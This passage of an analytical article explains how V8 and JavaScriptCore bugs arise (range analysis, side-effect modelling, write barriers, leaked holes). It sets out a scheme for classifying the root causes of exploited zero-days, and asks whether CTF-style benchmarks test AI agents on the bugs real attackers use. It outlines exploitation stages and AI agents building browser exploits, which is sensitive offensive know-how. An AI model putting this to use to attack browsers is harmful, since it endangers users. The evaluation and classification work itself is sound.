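# Root causes of JavaScript engine bugs in capture-the-flag competitions and in real attacks, and what AI evaluations leave untested

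## What JavaScript engines assume about their own data

A JavaScript engine is the part of a web browser that runs the programs in web pages. Chrome uses Google's V8, and Safari uses Apple's JavaScriptCore. Because the engine runs code from any page a user opens, a flaw in it may let a malicious page take over the renderer, the process that displays the page. Attackers do use such flaws. According to the V8 team's post *The V8 Sandbox*, every Chrome exploit that defenders caught between 2021 and 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, and 60% of the flaws behind those exploits were in V8.

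Engines are also a favourite target in capture-the-flag competitions (CTFs), where players break into prepared targets to obtain a secret string, the flag. Organisers take a working engine and add a flaw, called an injected bug. AI agents now attempt these challenges, and some observers take their successes as a sign of what AI systems could do to real browsers. Whether they are right depends on what goes wrong inside an engine when it corrupts memory.

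Memory corruption means that a program writes to memory outside the object it is working on, or treats the contents of memory as something they are not. In most software, this happens because a programmer forgot a check. V8's developers say that forgotten checks rarely cause their bugs. More often, the engine omits a check on purpose because an earlier step wrongly established that the check could never fail. That wrong assumption is the bug's root cause, and it is why rewriting V8 in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not solve the problem. Rust would protect the compiler's own code, but not the machine code that the compiler produces from a wrong assumption.

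### Hidden classes, element kinds and the hole

JavaScript programs do not declare types. A variable can hold a number on one line and a string on the next, and a script can add properties to an object at any time. V8 still handles objects as if they had fixed types, because this is faster. It gives each object a hidden class, an internal record of the object's layout, which is called a map in V8 and a structure in JavaScriptCore.

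The V8 article *Maps (Hidden Classes) in V8* illustrates this with a function that builds records of mountain peaks. A new record starts with an initial map, moves to a second map when the function adds `name`, and to a third when it adds `height`. The maps then branch, because some peaks get a `prominence` and others an `experience`. All records with the same map keep `height` in the same slot, so code that has checked a record's map can read that slot without searching for the name. If a record with a different map reaches that code unchecked, the slot holds something else. Treating an object as a type it does not have is usually called type confusion, a term that describes the symptom rather than its cause.

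Engines also classify arrays by what they hold. In V8's *Field Representations and Elements Kinds*, the array `[1, 2, 3]` starts as a packed array of small integers. Appending 4.56 turns it into an array of floating-point numbers, which V8 stores as raw 8-byte values. Appending a string turns it into the general kind, whose slots can hold pointers to objects. Arrays change from specific kinds to more general ones and rarely change back. Compiled code relies completely on the kind. When it reads from an array of the floating-point kind, it copies the bits without checking what they represent. If the slots actually hold pointers, the script receives an address as a number. In the reverse mistake, the engine treats a number chosen by the script as an address.

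That array now has five elements, so writing to index 9 leaves indices 5 to 8 empty. V8 then classes the array as holey and fills the gaps with the hole, its internal marker for a missing value. Code that reads a gap has to recognise the marker and search the objects the array inherits from. Scripts must never receive the hole. One V8 commit describes this as a contract inside the optimising compiler "which we unfortunately still don't check strictly".

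A stray marker could be dangerous because other parts of the engine gave the same marker a meaning of their own. V8's *Harden Map.prototype.delete and related methods* added checks because the code behind JavaScript's `Map` collections (no relation to V8's maps) could misinterpret a leaked hole, and it suggested using separate holes for separate purposes. V8 has since adopted that idea, so a hole that escapes from one subsystem no longer has a meaning in another. The current V8 architecture documentation lists distinct markers for array elements, uninitialised variables, hash tables and promises, among others.

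### From source text to machine code

V8's *Ignition* uses a small function that can illustrate the whole pipeline. The function takes an object `obj` and a number `x`, and returns `obj.y + x` if `x` is greater than zero and zero otherwise.

The parser reads the text and builds a syntax tree, a nested description of the function's statements and expressions. It also decides where each variable will be stored. V8 delays fully parsing many functions until a script calls them. Until then, it uses a faster preparser, which must record which outer variables those functions use. The parser also decides which reads of a variable need a check that the variable already has a value. All of this analysis happens before the code runs, so memory safety at this stage depends on the parser's account of variables matching what happens at run time.

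A generator then walks the tree and emits bytecode, compact instructions for V8's interpreter, Ignition. The example compiles to ten instructions. They refer to registers by number and to the property name "y" by its position in a table of constants, and the generator fixes the size of the function's stack frame in advance. The interpreter depends on the generator's numbers, and a register number beyond the frame or a position beyond the table would make it access memory unrelated to the function.

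While the interpreter runs, it collects feedback. The instruction that loads `obj.y` carries a slot number, and in that slot V8 records the map, or hidden class, of each object it encounters and how to find `y` in it. This record is called an inline cache. mrale.ph's *whats up with monomorphism* (2015) describes how such a cache grows from one hidden class to several, and how V8 stopped adding entries to a property load's cache after four. The recorded location is valid only for objects of the recorded class. *Polymorphic Inline Caches explained* points out that nothing generally guarantees that later objects at the same place in the code will belong to that class, so the engine has to check an object's class before using the recorded location.

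If the function runs often enough, the engine's JIT compilers turn it into machine code while the program runs. V8 has three of these compilers. Sparkplug translates bytecode into equivalent machine code almost instantly. Maglev and TurboFan use the feedback to produce faster code, but take longer to compile it. According to V8's *Maglev*, Maglev compiles roughly ten times slower than Sparkplug and ten times faster than TurboFan. If every `obj` so far had the same map, the optimised function needs little more than a comparison of maps, a load from a fixed offset and an addition. If the comparison fails, the code deoptimises, which means that V8 uses a table from the compiler, which must also be correct, to rebuild the interpreter's state and continue in bytecode.

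Every shortcut described so far has a check in front of it, but optimising compilers gain much of their speed by removing checks. Once Maglev has checked the shape of `obj`, it records the result and omits the check at the next use. This is safe only if nothing in between could have changed the object. Side-effect modelling is the compiler's record of which operations can make such changes. If one operation is missing from it, the compiler can keep relying on a shape that is out of date.

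In other cases the compiler emits no check and instead registers a dependency, so that V8 is notified if the assumption stops being true. The V8 article on maps gives an example where TurboFan copied a property's value into the machine code because no script had ever changed the property. When the script later assigned a new value, V8 discarded the compiled function. If the notification had failed, the function would have kept using the old value.

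JavaScriptCore also combines an interpreter with JIT compilers and faces the same kind of trade-off. *Sandboxing V8*, a slide deck by Google security engineer Groß, describes the analyses that V8's compilers rely on, which include type inference, range analysis, "pureness" analysis (whether an operation has side effects) and a model of the garbage collector. It also lists the kinds of safety at stake: an object has the expected type, an access stays within its bounds, and the object still exists.

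### One removed check

An array of four 8-byte floating-point numbers fills 32 bytes, and its valid indices are 0 to 3. A script can use any index, so ordinary code compares the index with the array's length before it accesses the storage.

TurboFan also performs range analysis, which calculates the values a number can take. Sergei Glazunov of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, gives a harmless example. After `a = Math.min(a, 1)`, a branch that requires `a > 2` can never run, so the compiler deletes it. The same reasoning applies to the array. If the analysis puts the index between 0 and 3 and the array's length is greater than 3, the check that the index is less than the length always succeeds, so the compiler removes the check.

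Now suppose the analysis is off by one and the index can be 4. If the check is still there, it fails because 4 is not less than 4, and the code falls back to the interpreter, which handles the out-of-range index correctly. Without the check, the machine code accesses memory starting at byte 32, the first byte after the array's storage, and reads or overwrites whatever is there. Since V8's objects sit close together in memory, the data there may well be another object's bookkeeping, such as its map or length. Glazunov's textbook case of a real bug of this kind is an off-by-one error in the rule for `String.indexOf`.

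An array access can go wrong even when the range is correct. The V8 team describes an invented function that loops through an array and converts each element to a number. A conversion can call code that the script's author supplied, and that code can shorten the array. The function then writes to a position that no longer exists. As with a range error, the program writes past the end of an array, but an engineer would fix the assumption about what a conversion can do, not the range arithmetic. Anyone who sorts bugs by the final bad access would group the two together.

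V8 has since hardened the step in the worked example. Wrong ranges had become very popular with attackers and had appeared in several CTFs, so the compiler stopped deleting these bounds checks and instead marked them as "aborting", which means a failed check crashes the program. This closed one route from a wrong range to memory corruption, but the exploit that Glazunov analysed used a different optimisation that relied on the same ranges.

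### Garbage collection and WebAssembly

A garbage collector finds objects that the program can no longer reach and reuses their memory. It starts from objects known to be live, follows their pointers and marks every object it reaches. V8 does part of this work while the script is still running, and it collects young objects separately from old ones. Both techniques depend on the write barrier, which notifies the collector when one object starts to point to another. The V8 readme on the subject lists what the barrier records, including pointers from old objects to young ones.

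*Garbage Collection*, a document for Google's Dart runtime, explains the danger more plainly than V8's own notes. The collector may have visited object A but not object B when the script stores a pointer to B in A and drops every other reference to B. The collector does not return to A, so it never marks B and frees it while it is still in use. When the engine later reuses that memory, A's pointer leads to the wrong data. The write barrier prevents this by marking B when the script stores the pointer.

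Barriers slow code down, so compilers omit them where they can. According to V8's account of Maglev, a newly allocated object needs none. But once another allocation may have taken place, the collector could have run and moved the object, so the barrier is needed again. Tracking when allocations may occur is a third analysis that can go wrong, alongside those of types and ranges. Marking objects while the program runs is also difficult in V8. *Concurrent Marking of Shape-Changing Objects*, by Degenbaev, Lippautz and Payer, notes that this traditionally requires objects to keep their layout, location and size, and that engines like V8 generally break these rules.

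Such bugs can arise without an optimising compiler. The V8 team estimates that roughly half of the bugs found and exploited in V8 have historically affected a compiler, while the rest were in runtime functions, the interpreter, the garbage collector or the parser.

V8 also runs WebAssembly, a compact binary format into which developers compile languages such as C++ and Rust, and which has its own type system. A WebAssembly module declares its types, and the engine verifies them before the code runs, so it relies much less on guesses from feedback. WebAssembly objects also carry V8 maps, but according to V8's documentation, the map's usual description is not enough for their fields, and the engine must take the field types from a separate runtime type associated with the map. For the engine to be safe, the two type systems must agree wherever a value passes between JavaScript and WebAssembly.

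### Injected bugs, zero-days and n-days

In the usual injected-bug challenge, the organisers apply a short patch that breaks something in a chosen revision of the engine, then build it, most often as d8, V8's stand-alone command-line program. Players receive the patch, the revision, the build and the address of a server that runs the same build. They send the server a script. No ordinary script can read the flag, so a player who returns it has made the engine do something it should not.

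Outside competitions, a bug that attackers exploit before a fix is available is called a zero-day, and a bug whose fix is already public is called an n-day. The same bug can be first a zero-day and then an n-day. Glazunov found evidence that attackers had used CVE-2019-13764, a V8 flaw, as a zero-day. Two researchers, Soyeon Park and Wen Xu, found it independently by fuzzing, which means automatically feeding odd inputs to a program, and reported it in November 2019. Chrome had a fix by the time Project Zero obtained the exploit.

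The three cases differ mainly in what the attacker knows at the start. A CTF player has the patch that introduces the bug, while someone working on an n-day can study the patch that fixes it. Someone looking for a zero-day has no patch and must find a flaw that the engine's reviewers and fuzzers have missed. Unlike the other two, the CTF bug was picked by the challenge's author, presumably because players could solve it in the time available.

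*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes CTF tasks as synthetic vulnerabilities in relatively small codebases. V8 challenges fit only the first part of that description, because V8's codebase is enormous. The benchmark's own 185 V8 tasks use n-days, which are real bugs with public fixes. The agent gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the bug, but the benchmark withholds the fix by default. As in a CTF, the target is a d8 build and the goal is to get a flag.

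An exploit primitive is a reusable ability that an attacker gains from a bug, such as reading an object's address or writing to a chosen location. Wang and colleagues describe exploitation as turning weak primitives into stronger ones until the attacker's own code runs.

The V8 sandbox confines corruption of V8's heap, the memory where the engine keeps its objects, to a reserved region. Inside that region, V8 uses offsets and table entries instead of raw pointers, so that an attacker who corrupts an object still cannot reach the rest of the process.

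In the typical attack described in *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (Groß, 2024), the attacker uses a V8 bug to corrupt memory, then gains the ability to read and write arbitrary memory, then executes code in the renderer, and finally exploits a bug in Chrome's outer sandbox. The V8 sandbox comes in the middle of this sequence. A d8 challenge ends before the last stage because d8 runs the engine without a browser, and organisers can also switch off the V8 sandbox.

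Once they have corrupted memory, bugs with very different causes can be exploited through mostly the same steps. An agent that has learned those steps from bugs where the engine gets a value's range wrong may never have had to reason about a missing write barrier or a parser that misplaced a variable. Do injected-bug challenges test AI agents on the kinds of bug that attackers use?

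## Collecting exploited bugs and assigning each a cause

To answer that question, an analyst needs a list of the engine bugs that attackers have exploited and the cause of each. This requires combining several public records, because most of them list exploited bugs without their causes.

### The public records

For older bugs, the best starting point is Project Zero's spreadsheet *0day "In the Wild"*, which lists zero-days that defenders detected in real attacks on users. The data begin on 15 July 2014, the day Google announced the team. The spreadsheet mostly covers products that Project Zero studies. It excludes software that its maker no longer supports, as well as bugs that attackers exploited after they became public but before a patch arrived. It includes leaked exploits if attackers very probably used them at some point, as with the leak from the surveillance company Hacking Team.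 In July 2024, the last update listed in the spreadsheet was still 20 April 2023, so it is of little use for bugs from 2023 onwards.

For some of these bugs, Project Zero also published a root-cause analysis. Maddie Stone, who started this effort at Project Zero in 2019, used a template that covers the bug's class, how the bug works, how attackers exploited it and may have found it, related bugs, and possible ways to prevent the whole class. The first batch covered 8 of the 20 zero-days from 2019. The team later moved the analyses to a public repository, *0-days Exploited In-The-Wild* (2021), and invited outsiders to add and correct entries. As of January 2025, the repository was last changed on 28 October 2024. Its newest analysis of a V8 bug covers one from 2022.

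Google's yearly reviews fill part of the gap. *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) announced that the tracking work had moved from Project Zero to the company's Threat Analysis Group, which follows the attackers. The review for 2025, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counted 90 zero-days across all kinds of products, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The reviews discuss selected bugs in detail but don't give a cause for each.

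The most current records are the vendors' advisories, which appear on the day of the fix. For each bug, a Chrome advisory typically gives the component, the kind of memory error, a severity rating, the person who reported it and the date of the report. If attackers may already have the bug, Google adds that it is aware that an exploit "exists in the wild". It usually restricts access to the bug report until most users have the update. Apple's advisories are similar, but JavaScript engine bugs are harder to identify in them because they often name only WebKit, Safari's whole browser engine, and not JavaScriptCore, its JavaScript engine. Apple began marking exploited bugs in November 2020.

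The last of the records is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started in November 2021. CISA uses it to tell federal agencies which flaws they must patch urgently. Intruder's *CVE-2026-85046* (2026) reproduces a typical entry, for a V8 bug that Google fixed on 3 September 2026. CISA added the bug on 4 September under the name "Google Chromium V8 Type Confusion Vulnerability" and gave agencies until 18 September to act, but the entry doesn't give a cause. The catalogue also mixes zero-days with bugs that attackers started exploiting after the fix, so it shows that someone exploited a bug but not when they began.

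### Deciding which bugs to include

Here, an engine bug is one whose fix changes V8 or JavaScriptCore. An advisory that names only the browser is not enough to classify a bug, because a browser contains a lot of code besides its JavaScript engine. The definition excludes Chrome's most recent zero-day, for example. According to Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* (2026), that bug is in libxslt, a library from 1999 that turns XML documents into web pages and that both Chrome and WebKit have used.

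Some bugs involve both the engine and its embedder, the program that contains it. These belong in the set if the embedder's code broke a rule that the engine relied on, even when the developers fixed the bug in the embedder.

The next step is to classify each bug as a zero-day or an n-day, and definitions differ. Project Zero counts a bug as a zero-day in its spreadsheet only if neither the public nor the vendor knew of it when defenders detected the attack. Charrier and colleagues require only that attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available. This looser definition is more practical because advisories give the date of the fix but rarely the date of the attack.

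Even the date of a fix can be ambiguous. V8's source code is public, so a fix may be visible there before Chrome users receive it. Other browsers built on Chrome's code can lag much further behind. Google describes a December 2022 attack on Samsung's browser, which was then running a seven-month-old version of that code. Chrome had already fixed one of the bugs used, but Samsung's users could not get the fix, so the n-day worked as a zero-day against them. A workable rule is to date each fix by the first stable release of Chrome or Safari that contains it, and to note separately any earlier public commit and any product that was still exposed.

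N-days belong in the set too if attackers used them. ExploitGym's V8 tasks are n-days, but a bug's inclusion in a benchmark doesn't show that anyone used it to attack users.

A bug counts as exploited if the vendor has said it was, or if it is listed in the spreadsheet or in CISA's catalogue. A researcher's demonstration does not count. For example, *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) describes how the security company XBOW used AI agents to build a complete attack on Chrome that began with a bug in one of V8's compilers. Google paid $250,000 for it. The demonstration is good evidence of what AI agents can do to a real browser, but it cannot show which bugs attackers choose.

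The V8 bug CVE-2026-0899 falls further outside the rule. In *CHECK Removed, Context Confused, Checkmate Achieved* (2026), the security company STAR Labs describes how its researchers worked out the cause from the fix while Google was still restricting the bug report. They could trigger the bug, but a safety check in V8 kept them from exploiting it, so they removed the check from their own copy and continued. Their work helps explain the cause, but it does not show that the bug was exploitable in the Chrome that people were using.

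### Chrome's zero-days in 2026

Google's release notes don't number the year's zero-days, so the running total comes from security firms and the press. Help Net Security's *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)* (2026) and Xakep's *В браузере Chrome исправили шестую 0-day-уязвимость в этом году* (2026) list the same first six bugs.

The first, CVE-2026-2441, was in code that handles font features, and Google fixed it in February. Two followed in March, CVE-2026-3909 and CVE-2026-3910, one in the graphics library Skia and one in V8. Xakep doesn't make clear which is which, but Exploit Intel, an unverified third-party source, places CVE-2026-3910 in V8, which would make CVE-2026-3909 the Skia bug. Google fixed CVE-2026-5281 in Dawn, Chrome's implementation of the WebGPU graphics standard, in April, and CVE-2026-11645 in V8 in June. It fixed two more V8 bugs in September,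 CVE-2026-85046 on the 3rd and CVE-2026-87491 on the 8th. Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026) counts the latter as the seventh. The eighth is the libxslt bug, CVE-2026-125350, which Google fixed on 9 November.

That makes eight exploited zero-days, four of them in V8. The total had not changed by the start of December. On 23 November Google fixed a critical bug in the system that turns Chrome's experimental features on and off, but Clubic's *Google corrige une rare faille critique dans Chrome* (2026) found no report of exploitation. Infobae's *Google corrigió una falla de Chrome que ya usaban atacantes* (2026), published on 30 November, still listed the libxslt bug as the eighth. The 1 December update contained 229 fixes, and Google's advisory reported no active exploitation, according to PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security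 flaws* (2026). Xakep puts the total for all of 2025 at eight.

The inclusion rules exclude nearly all the V8 bugs that Google fixes, because nobody has reported attacks that used them. One example is a type confusion in V8 that was fixed in the same update as the libxslt bug, according to IBTimes Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). The release of 8 September contained 230 fixes, and only one was for a bug with a known exploit.

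The choice of definition affects the count even more. Outside researchers reported the two September V8 bugs to Google on 4 and 6 August, about a month before the fixes. Google has not said when it learned of the exploits. If it learned of the exploits after those reports, it already knew about the bugs, so neither would count under Project Zero's definition. The number of V8 zero-days in 2026 is therefore four under the looser definition and between two and four under the stricter one.

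This situation is probably not rare. Google wrote in 2023 that researchers were increasingly reporting bugs that attackers turned out to be using already. The libxslt bug may be another case, but accounts conflict. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* that an anonymous person reported it on 6 November, and IBTimes Australia credits the researcher Arni Hardarson with reporting a separate flaw in the same component. Infobae and Information Age credit Hardarson with reporting the exploited bug itself, and Infobae dates his report to 12 October. The disagreement does not affect the engine count, but anyone who applies the stricter definition to all of Chrome will have to resolve it.

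### Four entries for each bug

Once a bug is in the set, the analyst records four things about it.

The first entry is the part of the engine that made the wrong assumption, which may not be the part where the bad memory access happens. For example, if a compiler removes a check it should have kept, the machine code makes the bad access, but the first entry is the compiler.

The analyst next writes the failed assumption as a sentence that should always have been true. The fix is the best evidence for it, since a good fix makes the sentence true again. Developers might add a check, correct the rule that calculates a range, or mark an operation as able to change objects. Google warns analysts to look for the true root cause and not stop at how attackers chose to exploit the bug. The two can differ because one mistake often allows memory corruption in several ways.

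A bug's direct consequence is the first memory error it causes, such as a write past the end of an array or a read that treats a pointer as a number. The record leaves out the exploit techniques that follow, because many unrelated bugs share them.

Finally, the analyst notes the conditions under which the assumption fails. For example, a particular compiler may need to have processed the function, or the garbage collector may need to run at a certain moment. These conditions matter for judging AI evaluations because they can be much harder to create for one bug than for another of the same class.

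In the V8 team's invented function from the previous section, converting an array element to a number shortens the array. The record for this bug would list an optimising compiler as the part, the belief that a conversion cannot change the array as the failed assumption, and a write past the array's end as the direct consequence. It would also list the conditions for that write, which are that V8 has compiled the function with the faulty optimisation and that the script supplies its own conversion code.

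Each record also needs a note on the evidence for its cause. The cause counts as confirmed if it comes from the fix or an analysis of the fix, provisional if it rests on a short description by the finder or a third party, and unknown if there is only an advisory label.

### Root-cause classes

Each class below groups bugs in which the same kind of assumption fails in the same part of the engine. Many bugs involve a chain of errors, each caused by the one before. The analyst classifies these bugs by the earliest failed assumption, the one whose repair would have prevented all the others.

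| Class | What the engine wrongly assumes | Rule for borderline cases |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler: side-effect modelling | An operation leaves an object unchanged after the compiler has checked it | Choose this if the check was right when it ran and a later operation made it out of date |
| Compiler: range analysis | A number stays within the range that the compiler calculated | Choose this whichever optimisation relied on the range |
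| Compiler: type inference | A value has the type, hidden class or element kind that the compiler worked out for it | Choose this if the conclusion was wrong from the start |
| Compiler: dependencies | The engine will discard compiled code when a fact behind it changes | Choose this if the code had no check because it relied on a notification that never came |
| Runtime: layout records | Hidden classes, element kinds and inline caches match the objects they describe | Choose this only if the error arises without an optimising compiler |
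| Runtime: missing check | A built-in function can use an index or argument safely as it stands | Choose this only if no more specific class explains why the check is missing |
| Runtime: leaked internal value | A script never receives the hole or another internal marker | If a compiler let the marker out because of a wrong type, choose type inference |
| Garbage collection | The collector will find every object that is still in use | If a compiler left out a write barrier because of a wrong type, choose type inference |
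| Parsing and bytecode | The parser's account of variables and the numbers in the bytecode match the running program | Choose this even if the failure only appears in compiled code |
| WebAssembly types | WebAssembly and the rest of the engine agree on a value's type | Choose this for bugs in the type rules or in passing values across the boundary; treat ordinary compiler errors as compiler bugs |
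| Embedder boundary | The rest of the browser follows the engine's rules for objects that both of them handle | Choose this if the error needs the embedder's code and cannot occur in the engine alone |

Side-effect modelling bugs and type inference bugs are the hardest to tell apart, because both make compiled code treat an object as something it is not. A bug belongs to side-effect modelling if the compiler's assumption about the object was true for a while, and to type inference if it was never true.

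Missing write barriers are similarly hard to classify. According to Exploit Intel, CVE-2026-3910 began when V8's Maglev compiler assumed that a value was a small integer when it could be an object. Small integers need no write barrier, so the compiler left the barrier out, and the garbage collector then missed a pointer. The rule for ties puts this bug under type inference, even though the last step was in garbage collection, because the compiler would have kept the barrier if it had inferred the type correctly. If the compiler had instead been wrong about when the collector could run, the bug would belong under garbage collection.

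Four of the classes in this scheme follow the list of compiler analyses in Groß's slides on the V8 sandbox. That list alone does not cover the roughly half of exploited V8 bugs that did not affect a compiler.

Most other published categories are much broader. Project Zero gave memory corruption as the root cause of 68% of the listed bugs when it introduced its spreadsheet. Charrier and colleagues use similar categories for 2025, with memory corruption next to injection flaws, access control and design errors. Such categories are useful for comparing a browser with a firewall or a mail server, but nearly useless for comparing V8 bugs with one another, because almost every bug in the set would fall under memory corruption. The "bug class" entry in Stone's template is more useful for this, but each analyst chooses the wording, so the entries have to be translated into common classes before anyone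 can count them.

### Why type confusion is a symptom

MITRE's standard list of software weaknesses has an entry for type confusion, CWE-843. IlSoftware.it's *Chrome sotto attacco* (2026) relays the definition, in which a program creates a resource as one type and later uses it as another, incompatible type. Google labelled CVE-2026-85046 as type confusion, and CISA used the term in the name of its catalogue entry for the bug.

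The definition is accurate, but bugs from most of the classes in the table can cause type confusion. Examples include a missed side effect, a wrong element kind, an object that the garbage collector frees too early, and a mismatch between WebAssembly's types and V8's. An engineer would fix each of these in a different place.

This suggests testing any proposed root cause by whether a developer could tell from it what to change. "The compiler assumes that this operation cannot run a script's code" passes this test, but "type confusion" and "out-of-bounds write" do not.

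The mistake would distort a comparison between competition bugs and exploited ones. Suppose most of the bugs in both sets produce type confusion. The two sets would look alike, even if every competition bug came from a missing check in a built-in function and every exploited bug came from an error in a compiler's model of side effects. An AI agent could then do well on the competition bugs without reasoning about a compiler.

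### Two V8 bugs from September 2026

A single sentence from the person who found a bug can help an analyst assign its cause, as with CVE-2026-85046. Salvatore Gulizia, who reported the bug, described it as an error in V8's compilers. A general array, which can hold pointers to objects, receives the map of an array that holds only small integers. Code that relies on this map does not handle pointers in the array, so it can treat an object's address as a number or fail to notify the garbage collector of a reference. According to Gulizia, an attacker could use the error to read and write anywhere in V8's heap.

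The fix is a second piece of evidence. OSV's *CVE-2026-85046* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, links to the commit and lists the two functions it changed, one in TurboFan and one in Maglev. Both functions handle calls to JavaScript's array `sort` method, so the same wrong assumption apparently existed in both optimising compilers.

The record for this bug can therefore list the optimising compilers as the faulty part, specifically their handling of array sorting. The failed assumption is that the element kind the compilers assign to the array matches its contents. As a direct consequence, later code misreads the array's elements, which Google labels type confusion. The bug requires TurboFan or Maglev to have compiled a function that sorts an array. Its class is type inference.

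That class is still provisional. When a script sorts an array, the comparison function it supplies can change the array during the sort. If the compilers noted the correct element kind at the start but failed to allow for such a change, the earliest failed assumption concerns side effects, and the bug belongs in the other class. Gulizia's sentence fits both explanations. The code that fixed the bug would decide between them, since it would either correct how the compilers choose the element kind or, if side effects were the cause, make them check the kind again after the comparisons.

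Jihyeon Jeong of Seoul National University reported CVE-2026-87491, which Google rated Medium and described as an out-of-bounds write in V8. Help Net Security notes that Google gave no further detail about the flaw or the attacks.

A write past the end of an array can have several causes. Someone familiar with V8's history might guess a range analysis error, but a missed side effect can also lead to one, as in the V8 team's invented function. So can a wrong element kind, because V8 stores some kinds of element in wider slots than others, and code that expects wide slots will run past the end of an array with narrow ones. The cause may also be a missing check in a built-in function, so the label doesn't establish that a compiler was involved.

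Each bug in a Chrome advisory has an issue number, which V8's developers normally cite in the commit that fixes the bug. An analyst who finds the commit can try to work out the cause from the change, as STAR Labs did with CVE-2026-0899. This does not always work, because a commit may combine the fix with other changes, or may block one route to the bug without revealing the underlying mistake. Google may eventually make the bug report public, and Jeong may publish an account. Until one of these sources gives a cause, the correct entry is "unknown". The same applies to CVE-2026-11645 while the only source is the official description, which reads "out of bounds read and write" in Averlon's *CVE-2026-11645* and gives no cause.

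| V8 zero-day | Part | Failed assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3910 | Maglev compiler | A value is a small integer | Provisional: third-party analysis by Exploit Intel |
| CVE-2026-11645 | Unknown | Unknown | Advisory label: out-of-bounds read and write |
| CVE-2026-85046 | Maglev and TurboFan compilers | An array's element kind matches its contents | Provisional: finder's description and the functions changed by the fix |
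| CVE-2026-87491 | Unknown | Unknown | Advisory label: out-of-bounds write |

Unknown causes limit what the data can show. If a set contains *n* bugs, of which *k* belong to a class and *u* have unknown causes, the true share of that class lies between *k/n* and *(k + u)/n*. For the four V8 zero-days of 2026, the share of compiler bugs is between 50% and 100%, if the two provisional codes are right. The share of range-analysis bugs is between 0% and 50%. The table is therefore consistent with attackers having stopped using range errors, or with range errors making up half of the bugs they used.

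### How errors get into the data

The most serious problem is that every source includes only exploits that someone detected. Stone (2020) pointed out that the exploits in the spreadsheet may therefore be very different from the ones attackers used. Nobody knows what fraction gets caught. Project Zero called each entry a failure by the attacker and warned against drawing broad conclusions about attackers from so few cases. It also advised against comparing platforms, because detection is likely to be much better on some than on others.

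One sign of this problem is a sudden change in the yearly totals. Stone gives 12 detected zero-days for 2018 and 20 for 2019. Project Zero's *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (2022) gives 25 for 2020 and 58 for 2021. Attackers may well have become more active, but 2021 was also the first full year in which Apple marked exploited bugs in its advisories. Totals for past years can also change. By July 2023, Google had raised the 2021 total from 58 to 69. A table of causes for a recent year is likely to gain entries later, so it should include the date the analyst compiled it.

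Falling numbers are also hard to interpret. Google counted 26 browser zero-days for 2021 and 15 for 2022, and Charrier and colleagues put browsers at less than 10% of the 90 zero-days of 2025. They take this as a sign that hardening is working, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding. Their figure is hard to reconcile with Xakep's count, since less than 10% of 90 is at most eight bugs for all browsers, and Xakep counted eight for Chrome alone. Perhaps Google's analysts assigned some of Chrome's bugs to other products, such as graphics drivers. In any case, an analyst should not take one year's total from one tracker and the next year's from another.

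Poor detection would leave some classes in a table of root causes empty or nearly empty. If a class has no exploited bugs, attackers may avoid it, or they may exploit it in ways that nobody has detected. The data alone cannot show which explanation is right. Detected bugs also tend to come in groups, because defenders who uncover one attack often find several exploits that the attacker used together. Ten bugs from two campaigns are weaker evidence about attackers in general than ten bugs from ten campaigns, so the record should include which bugs came from the same attack.

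When bug reports are restricted, the share of unknown causes is instead highest for the newest bugs and shrinks as details come out. When Project Zero first published its spreadsheet, 86% of the listed bugs had a detailed public analysis. Of the four V8 zero-days of 2026, only two have even a provisional cause in the table above. The explained bugs may not be typical. A finder who enjoys compilers is more likely to write about a compiler bug, and if few people write about the garbage collector, its bugs will stay among the unknowns. In that case, leaving unknown cases out of the total would make compiler bugs look more common than they are. The analyst should keep the unknown cases in the total and code them again a year or so later.

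Advisory labels introduce errors when a coder uses them to fill in missing causes. This is fairly easy to detect by comparing the labels with the assigned causes. In a sound data set, bugs labeled "type confusion" should fall into several cause classes, and bugs in one class should carry several labels. If every out-of-bounds bug is assigned to range analysis, the coder probably inferred the causes from the labels.

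Incomplete fixes can also distort the totals by letting attackers exploit nearly the same bug twice. Google classed 17 of the 41 zero-days of 2022 as variants of already public bugs. One was CVE-2022-1096 in V8, a variant of a bug that attackers had exploited the year before. Counting both bugs makes their class look more popular, though the second may result from a poor fix of the first. It helps to count the bugs once with every variant included and again with each group of variants as a single case.

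Even with full information, two careful people may assign different causes to the same bug. For example, Stone lists CVE-2019-11707, a Firefox bug from 2019, as a type confusion in `pop`, the method that removes the last element of an array. Firefox's compiler assumed that the element would come from the array itself, but under some conditions the engine could fetch it from an object that the array inherits from. A fuzzer found that the element could then have an unexpected type. The attackers instead used the fact that the lookup could run code from the script, which the compiler assumed was impossible.

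A coder who starts from the fuzzer's result will choose type inference, and one who starts from the attack will choose side-effect modelling. Under the rule for ties, both should trace the bug back to the assumption about where the element comes from, because checking it would have prevented both consequences. That assumption was wrong from the start, which suggests type inference. But one could reasonably object that the attackers' version is a classic side-effect bug, and that the class should reflect what the attackers knew how to find.

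Two people should separately assign each bug a cause, then compare results. The percentage of bugs on which they agree is misleading, because they will agree on some by chance, especially when one cause is very common. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this. If *p* is the observed share of agreement and *e* is the share expected by chance, kappa is *(p − e)/(1 − e)*. It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

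If two coders each label 12 of 20 bugs "compiler" and the rest "other", and their labels match on 16 bugs, their observed agreement is 80%. By chance, they would both choose "compiler" 36% of the time and both choose "other" 16% of the time, for a total of 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58.

With so few bugs, kappa is a rough estimate, and the individual disagreements are more informative. If many of them are between the same two classes, as the Firefox example suggests might happen with side effects and type inference, the rule for separating those classes needs revision. Where the coders still disagree after discussion, the data should keep both answers, so that anyone comparing exploited bugs with competition bugs can check whether the result depends on which answer they use.

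## What competition patches change in V8 and JavaScriptCore

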